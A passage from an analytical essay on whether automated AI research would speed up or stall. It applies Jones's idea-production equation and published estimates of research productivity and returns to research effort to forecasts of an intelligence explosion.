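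Suppose efficiency and research effort both triple every year. Efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, but each year three times as many people work on it, so research productivity falls by two-thirds a year. At that pace, it would fall 18-fold in less than three years, a drop that took 43 years in chip research.

Constant research productivity would have required efficiency to grow far faster than anyone has measured. Even on the slower estimate, the workforce doubles each year. If each researcher stayed equally productive, the number of times efficiency doubled in a year would also double each year. A threefold gain in the first year would be followed by a ninefold gain in the second, 81-fold in the third and 6,561-fold in the fourth.

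Progress may have accelerated somewhat, as Ho thinks possible. Suppose that efficiency tripled every year until 2024 and was growing tenfold a year by 2026. Efficiency would then be doubling about twice as often, but at the recent pace of hiring the workforce would have grown four- to ninefold. Productivity would still have fallen by roughly half or more. It therefore seems safe to conclude that productivity is falling, even though the estimates of efficiency are poor.

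The size of the fall is much less certain. As with chips, it is fairer to measure how much research productivity falls each time efficiency doubles. If effort and efficiency both triple every year, each doubling halves research productivity, which corresponds to a β of 1. If effort still triples but efficiency grows tenfold a year, each doubling cuts research productivity by about 28%. Across Ho's whole range for yearly efficiency growth, from twofold to fiftyfold, the fall per doubling goes from 67% down to 18%. In Bloom and colleagues' data, it was 13% for chips and about 90% for the American economy.

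AI research would then face steeper diminishing returns than chip research and milder ones than the economy as a whole. This calculation assumes a steady trend and depends heavily on the figure for effort. The companies in the staff estimates were small a few years ago and grew much faster than the field, just as Intel outgrew the chip industry. Academics and researchers at other companies also contribute ideas. If effort across the field grew by only half each year while efficiency tripled, research productivity would fall by about 23% with each doubling of efficiency. Counting all staff adds another error, since many of the people these companies hired don't do research.

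Other omissions make the fall in research productivity look too small. Ho doubts that better algorithms alone can explain the measured gains. A tenfold improvement every year would make DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet the two have fairly similar designs. He thinks better training data explain much of the difference. Companies have moved from raw web pages to filtered and artificially generated text, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Outside suppliers do much of this work, so counts of the companies' own staff exclude it. Ho also suspects that some algorithms help only at large scale. If so, part of the gain came from bigger training runs rather than research.

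Some of the measured progress may also do little to advance the most capable models. In a technique called distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with 3% of the training computation. That counts as a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but the usual calculation leaves out the computation used to train BERT, which DistilBERT could not have been made without. Some of the studies in the table try to exclude distilled models and still find rapid progress, so distillation can't account for all of it.

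Premise 2 therefore still stands, but how steeply research productivity falls is very uncertain. Estimates of whether AI research could speed itself up are uncertain for the same reason, because they rely on the same two growth rates, for efficiency and effort.

### Can a new paradigm refill the pond?

A field can recover if researchers find a new kind of problem to work on. In recent years, AI companies have put much more effort into reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises or programs that have to pass a set of tests. The model attempts a task, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Ho and a colleague estimate that training models this way to reason before they answer brought early gains on science and mathematics tests equivalent to about ten times more computation. At threefold growth a year, that is about two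 years of ordinary progress.

Thorstad's argument leaves room for this. Discussing Bostrom's suggestion that emulating human brains on computers could lead to rapid improvement, he grants that the first improvements to any new technology may come quickly. He denies only that the early pace would last long enough to produce a powerful superintelligence. For the same reason, he rejects an argument by Chalmers that draws on Alan Turing's success in designing early computers. Turing worked before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so his achievements are a poor guide to later research.

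One new paradigm wouldn't by itself show that research productivity will stop falling. AI research has already had several, including the switch to the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The efficiency estimates include the gains from such changes, and research productivity seems to have fallen anyway. To stop the fall, new paradigms would have to arrive faster than before or bring larger gains. In medicine, research productivity declined despite several generations of new treatments.

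Reinforcement learning could still turn out to be unusually productive. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish filtering pre-training text, which looks like a one-time gain, from making tasks for later training. Companies are only beginning to learn how to build good tasks, and AI systems could help build more of them. Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote even though training computation grew little, and he thinks better data is the best explanation. He raises the possibility that better tasks alone could be enough for runaway progress, but says he doesn't know how far this could go.

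The work that is easiest for AI to take over may also run out soonest. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing software run faster, and less in inventing new neural network designs. Some of the easy-to-check tasks can only be improved so far. If a piece of code already reaches 50% of a chip's maximum performance, its speed on that chip can at most double.

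Other gains shrink because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose that training a model involves two steps, each using half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that step's computation to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could help with the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and note that many people have informally observed AI systems hitting diminishing returns soon after starting to optimise an algorithm by themselves.

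A growth spurt and a lasting recovery would look the same at first. To tell them apart, researchers would need to track the efficiency of the newer training methods over several years, but Ho says there is too little public data on how much computation companies use for them.

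## The difference between a slowdown and a ceiling

Even if research productivity in AI is falling, the argument also depends on premise 4, that progress stops or nearly stops unless something offsets the fall. Bloom and colleagues' data can't show whether that premise is true, because they come mostly from fields where research effort kept growing. Predicting what happens when effort stops growing, or when AI supplies it, requires a mathematical model. Many recent analyses of AI self-improvement start from a model that Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced in 1995.

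### Jones's equation

The model consists of one main equation, which Jones (2021) explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. In the notation that Ord uses, it is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. For chips it could be the number of transistors, and for AI it is usually algorithmic efficiency. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets how productive researchers are at the start.
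- L is research effort, and λ is how strongly the pace of discovery responds to it. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, they make them only about 1.6 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work.
- β is how fast further improvement gets harder as A rises.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

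growth rate = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If research effort stays constant, each doubling of A divides its growth rate by 2^β. For chips, β is about 0.2, so the growth rate falls by 13% with each doubling. If β is 1, the growth rate halves. If β is 3, roughly the value for the American economy, it falls to an eighth.

The size of β also determines whether a fixed team's absolute gains grow or shrink. If β is below 1, the team adds more each year than the year before, even though its percentage gains shrink. If β is exactly 1, it adds the same amount every year, like the ten crop researchers with their 2 bushels. If β is above 1, the absolute gains shrink too, as Jones notes is the case for the American economy.

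Diminishing returns of this kind cause a slowdown without a ceiling. However large β is, dividing a positive number by A^β leaves a positive number. The growth rate can become tiny but never reaches zero, so the next improvement always arrives after some finite time. In *The End of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022), living standards "rise without bound, albeit at a rate that slows over time" when a constant population keeps producing ideas.

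### If the number of researchers stays fixed

When L is constant, the solution of the equation is:

A = A₀ × (1 + β × g₀ × t)^(1/β)

Here A₀ is the starting level, g₀ the starting growth rate and t the time since the start. A grows roughly as time raised to the power 1/β. If β is 0.5, it grows with the square of time, and if β is 1, it grows linearly. If β is 3, it grows with the cube root of time, so doubling A again takes about seven times as long as all the time already elapsed.

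Suppose that the first doubling of AI efficiency takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate that Chan and colleagues use for training. That pace is about a sixfold gain per year, in line with the main estimate that Ho and colleagues published in 2025. If the research workforce then stops growing, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last. With a β of 1, the second doubling takes 9 months, the third 18 months, the fourth 3 years and the tenth 192 years. The ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024 and take about 384 years in total.

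Almost anyone would call this a practical plateau. Efficiency would still rise 32-fold in the first twelve years, but the next three doublings would take another 84 years, and most people alive at the start would die before the last one. It would be reasonable to say that progress had "nearly stopped" by then, even though no ceiling exists.

The result depends heavily on β, though. A fixed workforce takes less than eight years to achieve the same thousandfold gain with the value for chips, but about 58 million years with the value for the American economy. Evidence that AI research is getting harder is evidence that β is above zero, which is compatible with either outcome.

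### If the workforce grows steadily

A fixed workforce is an unusual case. In most of the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, effort grew year after year. If it grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of technology settles at:

λ ÷ β × growth rate of research effort

Growth moves back toward this rate. If technology is growing faster, problems get harder faster than the larger workforce can compensate for, so growth slows, and the reverse happens if technology is growing more slowly. For chips, with research effort growing by about 7% a year, λ at 1 and β at 0.2, the formula gives 35% a year, which is how fast density grew. This match doesn't test the formula, because Bloom and colleagues calculated β from the same figures.

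The formula also implies that growth in ordinary economies could slow, because the number of human researchers can't grow faster than the population forever. Jones estimates that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950, and that population growth accounts for only 0.3 percentage points of this. Most of the rest came from changes that must eventually end, such as more years of schooling and a rising share of people in research. If population growth were the only source of growth left, income per person would take about two centuries to double. Jones does not predict that growth will fall that far, and he lists forces that could prevent it, including AI that replaces people as researchers.

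How soon a slowdown would arrive depends on β and on how fast the technology is improving. For an economy whose growth is falling from 2% a year toward 1%, Jones calculates that getting halfway takes 14 years if β is 3 and 203 years if β is 0.2. AI would adjust much faster, because rapid progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Suppose that efficiency is tripling every year, λ is 0.7, β is 1, and growth in research effort suddenly drops to 10% a year. Efficiency growth would then fall toward 7% a year, and Jones's formula implies that it would get halfway there in about eleven months. Such an abrupt slowdown could easily be mistaken for a ceiling, but efficiency would still double about every ten years as long as research effort kept growing at that rate.

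### If the workforce shrinks

The same equation does produce a true ceiling when research effort keeps shrinking. Jones worked this out for a world where people have too few children to replace themselves. If productivity is growing by 1% a year and the population starts to fall by 1% a year, income per person stops rising at 60% to 90% above today's level.

The ceiling exists because a team that shrinks by 1% every year does only a limited amount of work in total, equal to about a hundred years at its original size, and limited research produces limited progress. AI research would also have a ceiling if companies lost interest. Suppose efficiency began by doubling in 4.5 months, with λ at 0.7 and β at 1. If research effort then fell by 10% every year forever, efficiency would level off at about 27 times its starting value.

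Funding cuts are probably the most plausible way for falling research productivity to lead to a full stop. Investors could see that each dollar buys less progress, cut the budget, see even less progress and cut it again. Newman's widget factory, which could not pay for its next round of improvements, is an example. But the stop would come from the decision to abandon the research, and anyone who resumed it with full funding would make progress again. The cuts would also have to continue indefinitely, because if budgets fell by 90% and then stayed there, under the equation, progress would be very slow but would have no ceiling.

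### If AI does the research

The workforce behaves differently once AI supplies it. Suppose that AI can do all the research, that companies have a fixed stock of chips, and that A measures how efficiently an AI system runs. A company that doubles A can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort is then proportional to A, and Ord writes it as L = C × A, where C is the computing power devoted to the research. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

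growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Higher efficiency (A) makes the remaining problems harder, by an amount that depends on β, but it now also provides more researchers to work on them, whose contribution depends on λ. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, so the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, and they get longer if it is smaller.

Researchers usually express this threshold as r = 1, where r, the returns to research effort, is λ divided by β. They can estimate r from history, because the formula for a steadily growing workforce implies that r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If AI efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, r is 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates somewhat above 1, with wide error margins.

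The table compares a fixed human workforce with an AI workforce that grows with A. In every row, the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Who does the research | λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of people | any | 0.2 | – | 1.15 | 16 months | 7.6 years |
| Fixed number of people | any | 1 | – | 2 | 192 years | 384 years |
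| AI | 0.7 | 2 | 0.35 | 2.46 | 1,250 years | 2,100 years |
| AI | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.23 | 2.4 years | 11 years |
| AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| AI | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.87 | 1.3 months | 2.2 years |

With β at 1 and λ at 0.7, r is below 1, so the feedback loop is too weak to overcome diminishing returns and progress slows down. But even a weak loop can prevent a practical plateau. In this example, AI researchers produce the thousandfold gain in about 11 years, compared with 384 years for a fixed number of people, and the tenth doubling takes less than two and a half years.

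An r below 1 can also produce a much more severe slowdown. With β at 2 and the same λ, a thousandfold gain takes about 2,100 years. People who predict a stall therefore need evidence that β exceeds λ by a wide margin, not just that r is below 1, because the difference between β and λ determines how much longer each doubling takes than the last.

If r is above 1, the equation has the opposite problem and allows too much growth. In the last row of the table, each doubling takes so much less time than the one before that infinitely many would fit into the first 35 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen, and takes such a result as a sign that the model must stop applying before then. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested the equation on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in the table, and that some problems have to be solved one after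 another however many researchers there are. These doubts apply to the slow rows as well as the fast ones.

### Speed is not evidence about r

All the times in the table are proportional to the length of the first doubling. If AI researchers finished it in one month, the 11 years would become two and a half. With λ at 0.7, ten times as much computing power also cuts every doubling to a fifth of its length, but each one still takes 23% longer than the one before.

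For this reason, fast progress does not by itself show that AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a related model, in which an improvement takes time to affect later research. In that model, too, progress sustains itself only if the gain that feeds back into research outweighs the productivity lost as problems get harder. More computing power, spending or staff can speed up progress without making it self-sustaining. The same reasoning applies to predictions of a stall, since slow progress at a small, poorly funded laboratory would not show that its r was below 1.

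A measurement of r at one time also doesn't establish what r will be later. Jones's equation assumes that λ and β are constant, but Cunningham and colleagues avoid that assumption because the feedback could weaken as some other input becomes scarce. Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually drop below 1 because AI will meet computational and physical limits. Ord says that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we make strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. He still counts them as evidence, but suggests also watching whether the feedback is getting stronger or weaker.

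### Why "fading" progress may not stop

The terms used in this literature make it easy to mistake a slowdown for a stop. Chan and colleagues write that if r is below 1, "AI progress fades over time". Cunningham and colleagues call the same case "fizzling out" and define it as slower-than-exponential growth. In both papers, the growth rate is what declines. Progress can "fade" in this sense and still produce the thousandfold gain in 11 years, or keep rising in a straight line forever.

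The letter r is also confusing because it has two definitions. Ord uses it for the exponent of A once AI does the research, which is 1 + λ − β, whereas Chan and colleagues use it for λ ÷ β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so the threshold for acceleration is the same. Away from that threshold, they can differ a lot. If λ is 0.7 and β is 2, Chan and colleagues' r is 0.35 and Ord's is −0.3. An r of 0 means linear growth under Ord's definition, but under Chan and colleagues' it means that extra researchers achieve nothing.

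### Efficiency is not intelligence

In these models, A stands for efficiency. If A rises a thousandfold, a company can get the same ability from a thousandth of the computation, or run a thousand times as many copies, but the AI system does not become a thousand times as intelligent. Ord says such a model describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. He thinks it may give a lower bound on progress, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably choose the best mixture of efficiency and intelligence.

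Efficiency gains most clearly lead to better research when they reduce the computation needed to run a model, since halving it doubles the number of copies that the same chips can run. Most estimates, including the 4.5 months in the table, concern the computation needed to train a model. Better training efficiency lets a company train a more capable model with the same chips, but Chan and colleagues have to assume that the model's value as a researcher rises in proportion. They call this assumption "potentially questionable", and it could be wrong in either direction. They point out that a vast number of mediocre researchers might be no substitute for one genius, in which case capability gains would matter more than their model allows.

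Efficiency could also accelerate while capabilities did not, as Cunningham and colleagues note, for example if there were a hard ceiling on what a model could do. Ord gives a possible reason for such a ceiling. Much recent progress relies on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and it isn't clear that current methods would succeed at other tasks even with unlimited computing power. A company might then keep finding cheaper ways to train systems that excel at mathematics but remain only modestly capable in fields where a computer can't check the answers.

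Even the claim that ability has levelled off depends on the scale. As with chess ratings, exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so two people can disagree about whether the same system's growth is slowing. But they should agree about whether it has a ceiling, because if a number grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Ord shows that they can disagree about this too when one of the scales has a built-in maximum. Suppose that a system makes a mistake on one task in ten, then one in a hundred, then one in a thousand. Its accuracy rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9% and can never pass 100%, but the average number of tasks between mistakes rises tenfold each time. A test score may therefore flatten near 100% only because the test has a maximum score.

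### What would produce a ceiling

If research continues at a steady level, a ceiling requires some level of A at which further research achieves nothing. Jones's equation has no such level, because each doubling of A makes further improvement harder by the same factor. Given Ord's caveat about such simple formulas, this is not evidence that real AI has no ceiling. For example, training a model to a given ability must take some computation, so efficiency at that ability can't rise forever.

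The standard equation with a ceiling is the logistic:

dA/dt = k × A − k × A² ÷ K

K is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate when A is far below it. At first the second term is negligible and A grows exponentially. As A approaches K, the second term catches up with the first and growth falls to zero, which gives an S-shaped curve. Ord suggests two causes for a term like this. A system could be approaching some kind of perfection, so that little is left to improve, or its own size and complexity could be making further progress harder. The second cause could stop progress while the system was still far from the best possible.

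Suppose the ceiling, K, is a thousand times the starting level of A. When A has risen tenfold, its growth rate is still 99% of what it was at the start. After a hundredfold rise it is 90%, and it doesn't halve until A reaches half the ceiling. With a constant research team, productivity would hardly fall until A was close to the ceiling. In Jones's equation, by contrast, productivity falls from the beginning. If β is 0.2, it drops by 37% during the first tenfold rise in A, even though the equation has no ceiling.

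Falling research productivity is therefore poor evidence of a ceiling. A field's productivity can fall for decades with no limit in sight, as it did in chip research, or show no decline until the field is almost at its limit. Productivity can also fall as a field approaches a limit, so we can't infer the height of a ceiling from how fast productivity has fallen so far. To show that progress would stop, we would need separate evidence that a limit exists and where it lies.

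Some limits restrict how fast a system improves but not how capable it can become. Ord points out that if a system can gain only a fixed amount per year, its growth approaches a straight line, and if it can gain only a fixed percentage, its growth approaches an exponential. He finds a speed limit particularly likely because each round of improvement takes some minimum time. He sketches a possible intelligence explosion in which growth speeds up as AI takes over the research, then stops accelerating but continues at a new and much faster exponential rate, and flattens near a ceiling only much later.

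### How many better ideas are left

Whether a field slows down, nearly stops or reaches a ceiling depends partly on how many far better ideas remain to be found. Research can be pictured as drawing ideas at random and keeping the best one so far. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) proves a theorem that links the quality of the best draw to the number of draws and to how common extremely good draws are.

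The benefit of searching for more ideas depends on how their quality is distributed. The richest person in a random sample of a million people is likely to be many times richer than the richest in a sample of a thousand, because extreme fortunes are fairly common. If the quality of ideas is distributed like wealth, every tenfold increase in the number of ideas tried multiplies the quality of the best one by about the same factor each time, which gives the sort of growth in Jones's 1995 equation. The tallest person in a million, however, is only a little taller than the tallest in a thousand, and if quality is distributed more like height, much more searching brings only a little more improvement. If no idea can be better than some maximum, the best one found so far approaches a ceiling.

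Jones finds that even the case that resembles height can produce exponential growth if the number of draws grows fast enough, although it seems to favour a near-standstill. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, like recipes made from a list of ingredients. Each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, so ten ingredients allow about a thousand and twenty allow about a million. This growth can make up for the scarcity of good recipes, but somebody still has to find them, and testing a million combinations may cost far more than a laboratory can afford.

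### When each step costs exponentially more

Progress can slow almost to a standstill without reaching a ceiling if each equal gain takes several times as much work as the last. Suppose a research team of fixed size needs one year to raise a system's score by one point, ten years for the next point and a hundred for the one after. The team gains three points in 111 years, and the fourth takes another thousand. The score grows with the logarithm of time, which is the slowest of the unending growth patterns in Ord's table.

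Sceptics often describe AI in this way, since exponentially more computing power has brought only steady gains on many tests. But the description also fits Jones's equation. If one "point" stands for a doubling of efficiency, each point takes 2^β times as much research effort as the one before, so the effort required rises exponentially for any β above zero. Whether the workforce can keep up depends on how much each point adds to it. If every point doubles the number of AI researchers, the workforce also grows exponentially and may keep up, but if a point adds only a fixed number of researchers, the workforce falls further and further behind.

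Computer scientist Ed Felten offered a sceptical model of this sort in early 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Like Thorstad, he pointed to computer chess, where exponential growth in computing power brought only a linear rise in ratings. Felten supposed that designing machines might be similar, with exponential gains in a machine's intelligence bringing only linear gains in its design skill. Intelligence would then grow at a rate proportional to its logarithm.

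Under this assumption, intelligence at time T grows roughly as T × log T, which Felten describes as "barely more than linear". A machine that starts at 10 on some scale of intelligence and takes 4.5 months to reach 20 would take about 127 years to double ten times. By the time it reached 10,000, it would be gaining only four times as many points a year as at the start. This growth has no ceiling and the yearly gains never shrink, but it would not be an explosion, and many people would call it a practical plateau.

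Felten's conclusion depends on what a better designer contributes. In his model, a designer who is twice as good adds twice as many points of intelligence per year. Such a designer might instead double the yearly percentage gain. The growth rate would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, and intelligence would grow faster than any exponential. From the same starting point, ten doublings would take about two years. Ord analyses this pattern and thinks it plausible in some circumstances, for instance if each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, but he says duplicated work and scarcer ideas could easily prevent it.

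Felten admits that nobody can know for sure whether designing machines is like chess. He finds the comparison very plausible based on his knowledge of complexity theory, the study of how much more a computer can achieve with more resources. He places the burden of proof on those who expect an intelligence explosion.

Felten's model is hard to reconcile with measured growth in AI efficiency. In Jones's equation, nearly linear growth requires β to exceed λ by about 1. If research effort has been tripling every year and λ is no higher than 1, efficiency should have grown by at most about 73% a year. That is near the bottom of the published ranges, and every central estimate is at least threefold growth per year. Felten could reply that his model concerns intelligence, for which nobody has a comparable measure.

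## Whether AI researchers would multiply faster than the problems get harder

Premise 3 is that AI would not supply research labour fast enough to offset the fall in research productivity. A steep fall is not enough to establish this, as the example of computer chips shows. Chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is about 21.5 doublings. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity fell 18-fold over the same period, which is slightly more than four halvings. β is the number of halvings per doubling of density, or about 0.19. If λ is 1, the returns to research effort, r, are 1 ÷ 0.19, or about 5. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, provided that the technology supplies its own researchers.

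If chips had done their own research, and the number of researchers had risen in proportion to chip density, the workforce would have grown about three-million-fold over 21.5 doublings. The industry needed only 18 times as much research effort to keep density growing at the same rate, so progress would have accelerated, with each doubling taking 57% as long as the one before.

Nothing like this happened with chips, because a denser chip does not add a chip designer. Chan and colleagues point out that better chips did lead to better design tools, but that AI may differ in how much of the work on its successors it could do. The history of chips shows that research productivity can fall very far while the returns to research are still high.

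The disputes over the chip data don't change this conclusion much. The narrow measure of research spending, under which productivity fell 8-fold, gives an r of about 7, and the broad one gives 4.6. Even the figures for Intel alone, under which productivity fell 347-fold, give 2.5. If Bloom and colleagues exaggerated the fall, r was higher still. The assumed value of λ doesn't affect r, because density grew at a steady rate. If λ were 0.7, β would also be 30% lower.

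Bloom and colleagues report a β of 3.4 for the American economy, whose productivity doubled only about twice in 85 years. This makes r about 0.3. The table adds other cases from the same study, again with λ at 1.

| What improved | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| US economy | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Corn yields | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 | 0.1 or 0.2 |
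| Wheat yields | −6.1% or −3.3% | 6.8 or 3.7 | 0.1 or 0.3 |
| Sales of listed US firms | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Stock market value of listed US firms | −9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |

A doubling doesn't mean the same thing in each row of this table, so the numbers can't be reliably compared with one another or with the threshold of 1. A sceptic could fairly reply that chips are the exception in the table, and that premise 3 would be true by a wide margin if AI research resembled wheat breeding, but both points depend on such comparisons.

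### Why the unit matters

r compares the growth of a technology with the growth of research effort, so it depends on how we measure the technology. If every transistor on a chip becomes half as wide, four times as many fit into the same area. An engineer who tracked width on chips of constant size would count 10.75 halvings instead of 21.5 doublings, and would calculate an r of 2.6 from the same research.

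Replacing A with A^k multiplies r by k, because the new measure grows k times as fast while the number of researchers stays the same. (In Jones's equation, λ is unaffected and β becomes β ÷ k.) The American economy's r of 0.3 would rise to about 1.2 if economists reported the fourth power of productivity, but the economy would be no closer to explosive growth. Logarithmic scales such as chess ratings cause a further problem. If r is constant when we measure a player's odds of winning, it keeps falling when we measure the rating, so we can learn little about the threshold from the slow rise of chess ratings.

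To test premise 3, we have to measure A in research labour, so A should double when the AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips can do twice as much research. Any other measure needs a conversion factor c, which is the number of times research labour doubles when A doubles once. Progress then accelerates if c × r is above 1. This product is the same in every unit, because changing the unit in a way that multiplies r by k also divides c by k.

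If A is how efficiently an AI system runs, c is 1. For chip density between 1971 and 2014, c must have been small, so an r of 5 produced no explosion. In Jones's equation, a c of only about 0.2 would have produced one, meaning 14% more research labour with each doubling of density.

### Estimates for AI software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month and doubles its efficiency after two papers, so the same chips can then run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, compared with two months for the first doubling, and progress is slowing (r is about 0.6). If it takes three papers, they need one and a half months, and progress speeds up even though the problems have become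 harder (r is about 1.7).

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines r as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. This is equivalent to Jones's equation with λ = 1.

In 2024, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI estimated r from historical data, using the number of researchers in a field to represent research effort. Their central estimate for image recognition, which Forethought reports, was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. They also studied other kinds of software, with these central estimates:

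- 0.8 for chess programs
- 1.1 for linear programming, which finds the best plan under fixed constraints
- 1.6 for reinforcement learning, measured by how much experience a system needs to learn a task
- 3.5 for programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true

Forethought considers these four estimates less relevant to the most advanced AI than the one for image recognition, but they show that r can be several times higher for some kinds of software than for others. Only the estimate for chess is below 1, which gives some support to Thorstad and Felten, who both use chess as an example of diminishing returns.

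Forethought also gives a rough estimate of r for algorithms in general, which is 4. It compares a survey of many families of algorithms, in which the median family became 28% more efficient per year on large problems, with the number of American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which grew by about 7% a year. Forethought advises taking the result with "an especially large grain of salt", and it deserves even less weight than that suggests. Most programmers don't invent algorithms, so their number is a poor measure of the effort that goes into improving them. The survey also found that close to half of the families hardly improved. If slightly more had stagnated, the median, and therefore r, would have been near zero.

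The estimates that Chan and colleagues rely on come from Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), who studied image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of different people who had published in each field as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are much wider, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the interval for language models, the field most relevant to current AI, lies entirely above 1.

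The widest interval covers almost every outcome in this dispute. At its bottom end, 0.38, with λ at 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the second doubling would take 14 months, the third three and a half years and the fourth eleven years. Progress would in practice plateau after a sixteenfold improvement. At the top end, 2.7, each doubling would take about two-thirds as long as the last. The data therefore favour acceleration but don't rule out the severe slowdown that the argument for a stall requires.

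Staff numbers at AI companies provide a rough check. Cunningham and colleagues cite two- to threefold yearly growth in staff, which gives an r between 1 and 1.6 if efficiency triples each year. If efficiency only doubles while staff triples, r is 0.6. If efficiency grows tenfold, as in Ho's best guess for all training, r is between 2 and 3.3. The uncertainty about efficiency alone could put r on either side of the threshold.

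Several estimates cluster between 1 and 2, but this agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the studies are not independent. Ho contributed to both Epoch AI's estimates and the later ones with Whitfill, and Eth and Davidson co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which uses those later estimates. The studies also share a method, so an error in counting researchers or measuring efficiency could affect all of them in the same direction.

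### How quickly progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how long full automation would take to make software progress ten times faster. They ignore any shortage of computing power or data and proceed as follows:

1. They average the central estimates from the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39.
2. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long.
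3. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4, the third 2.6 and so on. Nine doublings take about 17 months.

A year's worth of progress at the original pace would then take about five weeks. Without acceleration, the same nine doublings would have taken about 40 months.

The arithmetic is correct, but the equation is close to breaking down when progress becomes ten times faster, at about month 17. If the doublings kept shortening at the same rate, infinitely many of them would fit into the first 19 months. For any r above 1, the equation gives tenfold speed after nine-tenths of the time it takes to reach infinite speed. Something must slow progress before month 19, and the slowdown could well start before month 17.

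The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of discovery by about 2.6, whereas duplicated work should make the pace less than double. λ could still be above 1. Bloom and colleagues mention that the economist Michael Kremer considered this possibility, because researchers might benefit from being part of a larger network. But when efficiency and effort both grow steadily, the data are enough to estimate the ratio of λ to β but provide very little information about either number separately, so the 1.40 deserves much less confidence than the r.

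This matters because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, while r is their ratio. The table shows the same calculation with lower values of λ and r still at 1.39.

| λ | β | Improvement in efficiency before progress is ten times faster | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 360-fold | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 130,000-fold | 32 months |

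With λ at 0.7, the acceleration takes nearly twice as long, but the third column is more important. Progress becomes ten times faster only if r stays at 1.39 while efficiency on the same chips improves 130,000-fold, compared with 360-fold in the original calculation. For comparison, the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If researchers duplicate much of one another's work, a large acceleration therefore requires the historical trend to continue over a far wider range than anyone has observed.

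Even the 360-fold improvement could be too much to expect, because it assumes a constant r. Forethought points out that r falls as software approaches its limits, so the date of automation matters. If AI takes over the research soon, r is more likely to be above 1 than after decades of further human research, which may use up the period of high returns.

### Why r could be higher or lower

Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the estimates of r could be wrong. One of these, which Ho also raises, probably makes the estimates too high. Some improvements, such as the transformer, bring large gains only in big training runs, and companies were rapidly enlarging those runs in the years the data cover. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would find fewer improvements of this kind, and r would be lower.

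Other omissions could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates cover only pre-training and leave out later training and the software tools that let a model search the web or run programs. Forethought thinks that including these might double r, and that counting new abilities, not just reductions in the compute needed for old ones, might double it again. Its best guess for r is about 1 to 4, before correcting for scarce experimental compute.

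Both doublings are judgements rather than measurements. They also raise the estimate of research output without raising the estimate of the effort that produced it. This would inflate r to the extent that the original count of researchers left out people who worked on later training.

A count of researchers can include too few people or too many. Ideas move between fields, so a count limited to language researchers misses people elsewhere whose work improved language models. For example, the transformer uses shortcuts between layers, called residual connections, that earlier work on image recognition had made popular. A count of everyone in AI includes many people whose work never affected language models. Chan and colleagues note that leaving people out biases r only if the omitted group grew at a different rate from the counted group. If the omitted group grew more slowly, total effort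 also grew more slowly than the estimate assumes, and the true r is higher.

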